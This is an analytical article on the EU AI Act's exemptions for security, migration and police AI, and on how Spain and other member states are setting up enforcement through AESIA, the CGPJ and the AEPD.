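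Article 111(1) gives AI components of the EU's large databases until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act if they enter service before 2 August 2027. These databases include the Visa Information System and ETIAS, the new travel authorisation system, both of which will use algorithms to assess whether travellers pose a security, migration or epidemic risk. The bans in Article 5 apply throughout, although Statewatch calls the delay a total exemption until 2030.

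The databases get only five months longer to comply than other older public-sector systems. Their larger advantage is that they apparently keep their grace period even after a significant design change. Other old systems lose theirs after such a change, but Article 111(1) sets no such condition for the databases. The EU could therefore rework its profiling of travellers several times before the duties begin.

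Many of those travellers will be abroad, and the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU. A visa applicant in Morocco would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, although Statewatch notes that data protection law or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights might provide one. The applicant would still benefit indirectly from the provider's duties to test the system and check its data.

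### What governments asked for, and why

Maggiore and colleagues analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and interviewed participants in the negotiations. On 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported this position.

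In October 2023 Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing as "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Spain was chairing the Council at the time, and its police already used such tools. A month later, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. In late November, France and six other states asked for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition, and Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones.

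The dated minutes are very good evidence of what governments wanted, but weaker evidence that France caused the result, because eight other states backed its main demand and might have won without it. Police also lobbied. A Europol document that Statewatch obtained attributes "important changes" in the Council's position to an informal group of senior officers, though lobbyists have an interest in exaggerating their success. The governments also made concessions, accepting independent approval for live facial recognition and a list of crimes limited to 16.

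They had serious reasons for their requests. When someone abducts a child, the first hours matter most, and a city's cameras can look for the child's face in far more places than officers can. The same is true of a known terrorist on his way to an attack. A complete ban would deny police a useful tool, and the government would have to explain this to the victims' families. Some police work also requires prediction. An officer with one patrol and five women reporting threats must judge who is in most danger, and a well-tested score might do this better than someone who is tired. The treaty also leaves national security to the member states, and voters blame their own government when security fails.

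These reasons support some exemptions much better than others. The search for a missing child justifies a narrow exception for live facial recognition, though critics can reply that the cameras must scan everyone to find one person. That search doesn't justify emotion recognition at borders or a secret register. France's warning in November 2023 that companies might move to regions with less respect for fundamental rights was about industrial policy and had little to do with public safety.

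### The critics' verdicts

In August 2025, AlgorithmWatch called the Act an important initiative for fundamental rights "with major flaws". It welcomed the right to an explanation, the right to complain and the public database. It made much the same complaint about migration as the earlier joint statement on people on the move, though that statement can't count as a judgement on the final text.

In November 2025, Danes je nov dan also treated the Act as a foundation, asking Slovenia to define national security use narrowly, tighten the authorisation of facial recognition on recorded footage, and list all public-sector AI in a public register. This is probably the most practical response, because the Act expressly lets member states adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification.

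Other critics were harsher. In January 2025, Sarah Chander of the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice called the Act "a pro-industry instrument". In spring 2025, Statewatch concluded that the Act would make it extremely difficult to supervise police and migration AI in any meaningful way, but expected court cases to strengthen parts of the Act.

The critics differ most on how much the exemptions will matter. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that they would have little practical effect, because an exception in the AI Act doesn't make a practice legal under constitutional or other national law. He is right about the law, and the German prison project that changed course after criticism from a data protection authority suggests rules outside the AI Act can work. Rosamunde van Brakel, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied in effect that such protection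 usually comes after the violation, and that the people affected often can't complain or don't trust that anyone will listen. Her objection seems especially strong for prisoners and asylum seekers.

Bellio is linked to *New technology, old injustice*, but Ferris and Lyall wrote its legal criticism, which is one of the harsher verdicts. They report that the national studies, including the Spanish one, all concluded that these policing systems "must be prohibited". The Spanish study's conclusion is much more critical than AlgorithmWatch's mixed verdict on the Act, though it concerns the systems themselves rather than the meaning of Article 5.

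## How Spain and other member states are setting up enforcement

The parts of the AI Act that bind police and prisons will only matter if somebody checks compliance, and the Act leaves most of that work to national authorities. Spain announced an AI agency before any other country in Europe, but in August 2026 its parliament was still considering the law that would let the agency impose fines.

### The enforcement bodies and the right to complain

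Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documentation, test a system, and order the provider to change or withdraw it. A notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk systems before anyone may use them. One of the market surveillance authorities also acts as the single point of contact for the European Commission, other governments and the public.

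Article 77 also gives powers to bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. They can obtain the documentation that the Act requires for a high-risk system and, if it is insufficient, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. These powers would be useful for examining a tool like RisCanvi, which Eticas had to audit without relying on the operator's cooperation. However, an older public-sector tool may have no such documentation before 2030.

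The EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It isn't the place to complain about a prison's risk score.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants don't have to be personally affected, so a newsroom or a campaign group can complain too. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't guarantee a decision. Data protection law, by contrast, entitles complainants to learn the outcome and to go to court if the authority ignores them.

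### AESIA, from plan to agency

AlgorithmWatch's *What to expect from Europe’s first AI oversight agency* (2023) described the Spanish government's plans for AESIA. Pablo Jiménez Arandia, not Bellio, wrote it.

AESIA's early budget was €5 million, with a staff of 40, all civil servants with technical, administrative or legal backgrounds. Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser to Carme Artigas, the secretary of state for digitisation, said the government wanted a bigger budget but needed the finance ministry's approval. One option was to let AESIA keep the fines it collected. That would have been a bad incentive, because it would have rewarded the agency for pursuing rich companies and given it little reason to look at a police force that it couldn't fine.

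Judith Membrives, a digital rights activist, asked how a staff without any social scientists would notice the social effects of AI. Ruiz de Toledo didn't rule out bringing in other professionals, but acknowledged that this would be hard to justify in a public body of this kind.

Companies had a much clearer role. The government was preparing a "sandbox", in which firms volunteer to test their systems against the coming rules, and had hired the consultancy Deloitte and the association OdiseIA to draft compliance guides. Ruiz de Toledo said the sandbox "turns regulatory logic on its head", because companies would try out the rules first and the government would learn from the problems. This is a reasonable way to prepare for a law that was still changing, but the government could also have invited the people affected by these systems. More than fifty organisations had asked in September 2022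 to help design the agency. Artigas's team met several of them weeks later but had not contacted them again four months after that meeting.

The government was hiring outside firms to define AESIA's internal processes, and David Cabo, co-director of Civio, warned that the knowledge would stay with those firms. Other contracts covered both a laboratory for "informal audits" of high-risk systems and good-practice manuals for public administrations, which AlgorithmWatch thought should apply to RisCanvi, Veripol and VioGén. Miguel Valle del Olmo, a senior official, replied that outside companies and Artigas's team would do this work and hand the results to AESIA once it opened.

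AESIA opened later than planned. Artigas's team hoped to have it running by autumn 2023. The government approved its statute that August, but the agency's supervision was to be voluntary, through quality seals, until the EU law arrived, according to Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2023). The first employees joined in the summer of 2024. A year later the agency had around 30 people, in temporary premises lent by the city of A Coruña (AESIA, 2025).

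AESIA's review of that first year lists more than a hundred events and a mailbox for questions from the public. It mentions monitoring of possibly banned systems but no inspections, orders or fines, and it leaves out the laboratory and the manuals. Explaining a new law is legitimate work, and an agency with 30 staff and no power to fine could hardly have done much more. But the review doesn't show whether AESIA examined any police systems.

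AESIA changed director in December 2025. Its current head, Alberto Gago, said in an interview that AI is not out of control but needs more transparency to earn trust, according to Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026). In August 2026, the government changed the limits on AESIA's future spending so that the agency could sign agreements and contract services, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). Cabo's objection would also apply to these services if they include the technical analysis of AI systems, but not if they are routine office support.

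A month later, AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania to advise them on applying the Act, under a European project that covers all three countries. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) called the visit a success. AESIA probably has useful experience with the sandbox and setting up an agency, though not with sanctions.

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) is almost certainly wrong to say that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply then, but Spanish law allows an authority to punish only under a statute that defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital makes this point in its press release on the bill, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará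 una supervisión humana* (2026).

### Who would supervise whom under the Spanish bill

The missing statute is the bill on the good use and governance of AI. The government approved a first draft in March 2025 and chose the urgent procedure (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025), but then took more than fourteen months to send the bill to the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. Members had until 30 June 2026 to propose amendments to the text, published as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). In August, a Congreso de los Diputados dossier still described it as a bill for the economy committee.

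The bill divides supervision by subject:

| Use of AI | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Policing and courts, including the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition | General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) |
| Migration, asylum and borders, and most other biometric identification | Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts |
| Education, employment, most essential services, and elections | AESIA |
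| Credit scoring and insurance | Financial and insurance regulators |

AESIA would therefore supervise the exam software in Bellio's 2023 article. If VioGén, RisCanvi and the Basque questionnaire count as AI, the CGPJ would supervise them as law enforcement tools.

AESIA would not supervise police use of AI, because Article 74(8) requires the authorities overseeing AI in policing, migration, courts and elections to be especially independent. In 2023 the government promised that AESIA would be independent of it, but the bill shows that this work is unfinished. The bill gives the government six months from the law's entry into force to propose new rules for AESIA, including a guarantee that nobody can give it instructions. AESIA's powers over elections would start only when those rules take effect.

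The CGPJ appoints and disciplines Spain's judges. It has advantages as a supervisor of police, since it doesn't answer to the interior ministry and already oversees how courts handle personal data. But it isn't a technical body, and would probably depend on the help that the bill allows AESIA to offer other supervisors. It is also vulnerable to political deadlock, as when parliament failed for more than five years, until 2024, to agree on its new members. And judges see some of these scores, including the Basque one, so the CGPJ would be checking tools that influence the judges it governs. That might help it understand the tools better, or make it more reluctant to announce that judges have relied on a bad one.

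The CGPJ would also act as the notified body for police biometric systems that need outside certification, because the Act requires the market surveillance authority to take that role. It would therefore certify a facial recognition system and later inspect it. This arrangement keeps private certifiers away from police secrets, but an authority that has approved a system may be slow to find fault with it.

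La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office, overstates AESIA's position when it calls the agency the "árbitro", or referee, in its slides on the bill. AESIA would chair a committee of all the supervisors, but the committee's decisions wouldn't bind the CGPJ or the AEPD. The State Secretariat for Security, the part of the interior ministry that runs VioGén, would also take part when the committee discusses AI for public security. The police should be able to explain their systems to a supervisor, but a permanent place in the supervisors' own discussions is harder to justify.

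The bill would punish police for using live facial recognition outside the Act's exceptions. But it has no procedure for authorising use within those exceptions, so it probably isn't the national law Spanish police would need before they could start using the technology.

### Complaints, fines and public bodies

Suppose a prisoner in Catalonia believes that RisCanvi breaks the Act. Under the bill, the prisoner could complain through a single window at AESIA, which would have ten working days to pass the complaint to the CGPJ. The CGPJ could then inspect the system, order corrections, open a case or close the file with reasons. But complaining wouldn't make the prisoner a party to the case, and the bill requires the authority to send its decision only to affected people who are parties, so the prisoner might never learn that the complaint was right.

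Prison staff are more likely than prisoners to know about RisCanvi, so the bill's whistleblower protection may be more useful. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through their work and reports it through the official channels.

The bill keeps the Act's maximum fine for banned practices. Its other ceilings, with the higher figure applying to large companies, would be:

- €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to report a serious incident;
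- €7.5 million or 1% for "serious" breaches, which include most failures to meet the high-risk duties;
- €500,000 or 0.5% for minor breaches.

The government presents these limits as matching the Act, but the ceiling for "serious" breaches is at most half of the Act's, and it is unclear whether a member state may cut it that far. A company that admits the breach and pays voluntarily could halve its fine again. The bill is stricter than the Act on one point, because it makes failing to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment a serious breach, while the Act's list of fines leaves that duty out.

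These fines would not apply to public bodies. If a prison service or police force broke the rules, the supervisor would declare the breach, issue a warning and order the body to stop or repair the damage. Individual officials could face disciplinary action. The Act lets each state decide whether to fine public authorities, and Spain already exempts them from fines under data protection law.

There is a decent argument for exempting public bodies from fines, because a fine on a prison service only moves public money from one account to another and may leave less for prisoners. An order to switch off a system could do more. But the exemption makes part of the bill look odd, because the bill grades offences that only police can commit, such as searching recorded footage for a face without requesting authorisation, and then excludes police from the fines for them. The deterrent would have to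 be embarrassment, but the bill doesn't make clear whether AESIA must publish warnings to public bodies along with the fines on companies.

The bill's inventory of public-sector AI might help, since it isn't limited to high-risk systems. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital added it because respondents to the public consultation asked for it. But it covers only systems that the central state uses in administrative procedures, which leaves out the Catalan and Basque tools. It also excludes information that Spain's transparency law allows authorities to withhold, for example to protect public security or criminal investigations. The interior ministry could probably keep VioGén out on those grounds.

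The AEPD has already issued warnings about AI projects without needing the bill. In September 2026 it warned a company considering an AI tool to screen CVs, according to AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026). In October it announced warnings to two town councils over video surveillance projects with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). The agency almost certainly relied on data protection law, which lets it warn an organisation before a project starts. For now, data protection law is the more useful route for someone in Spain who objects to AI cameras.

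### Other member states, and the argument over delay

Spain and many other member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Denmark met it with a law that took effect that day and put its Agency for Digital Government in charge. Italy passed its law in September 2025. That month, 31 organisations wrote an open letter about the delays.

How quickly a country sets up enforcement is a poor measure of its quality, though. Italy gave market surveillance to its national cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister's office. Spain's slower plan at least puts police AI under a body outside the government.

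The digital omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. One argument for the delay was the missing authorities, but the better one was that technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies were supposed to develop tests for such terms. A provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. Without them, a small company would have had to guess what the law required, pay lawyers and engineers to act on the guess, and perhaps redo the work a year later. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

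Critics replied that the delay would harm the people affected by these systems, and that governments shouldn't gain extra time from their own failure to appoint regulators. They are right about the regulators, but the lack of standards is a serious argument for delay, because a supervisor would have struggled to punish a company for failing to meet standards that didn't exist.

Several of the postponed duties don't depend on technical standards. A prison service, for example, can assign trained staff to oversee a risk score, tell prisoners about it, and record whom it might harm without them. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for these duties and delayed only those that depend on standards.

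The delay also lets more systems qualify for the Act's lenient treatment of older systems. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market as late as November 2027 can now benefit, as can a police force or prison service that starts using one that month.
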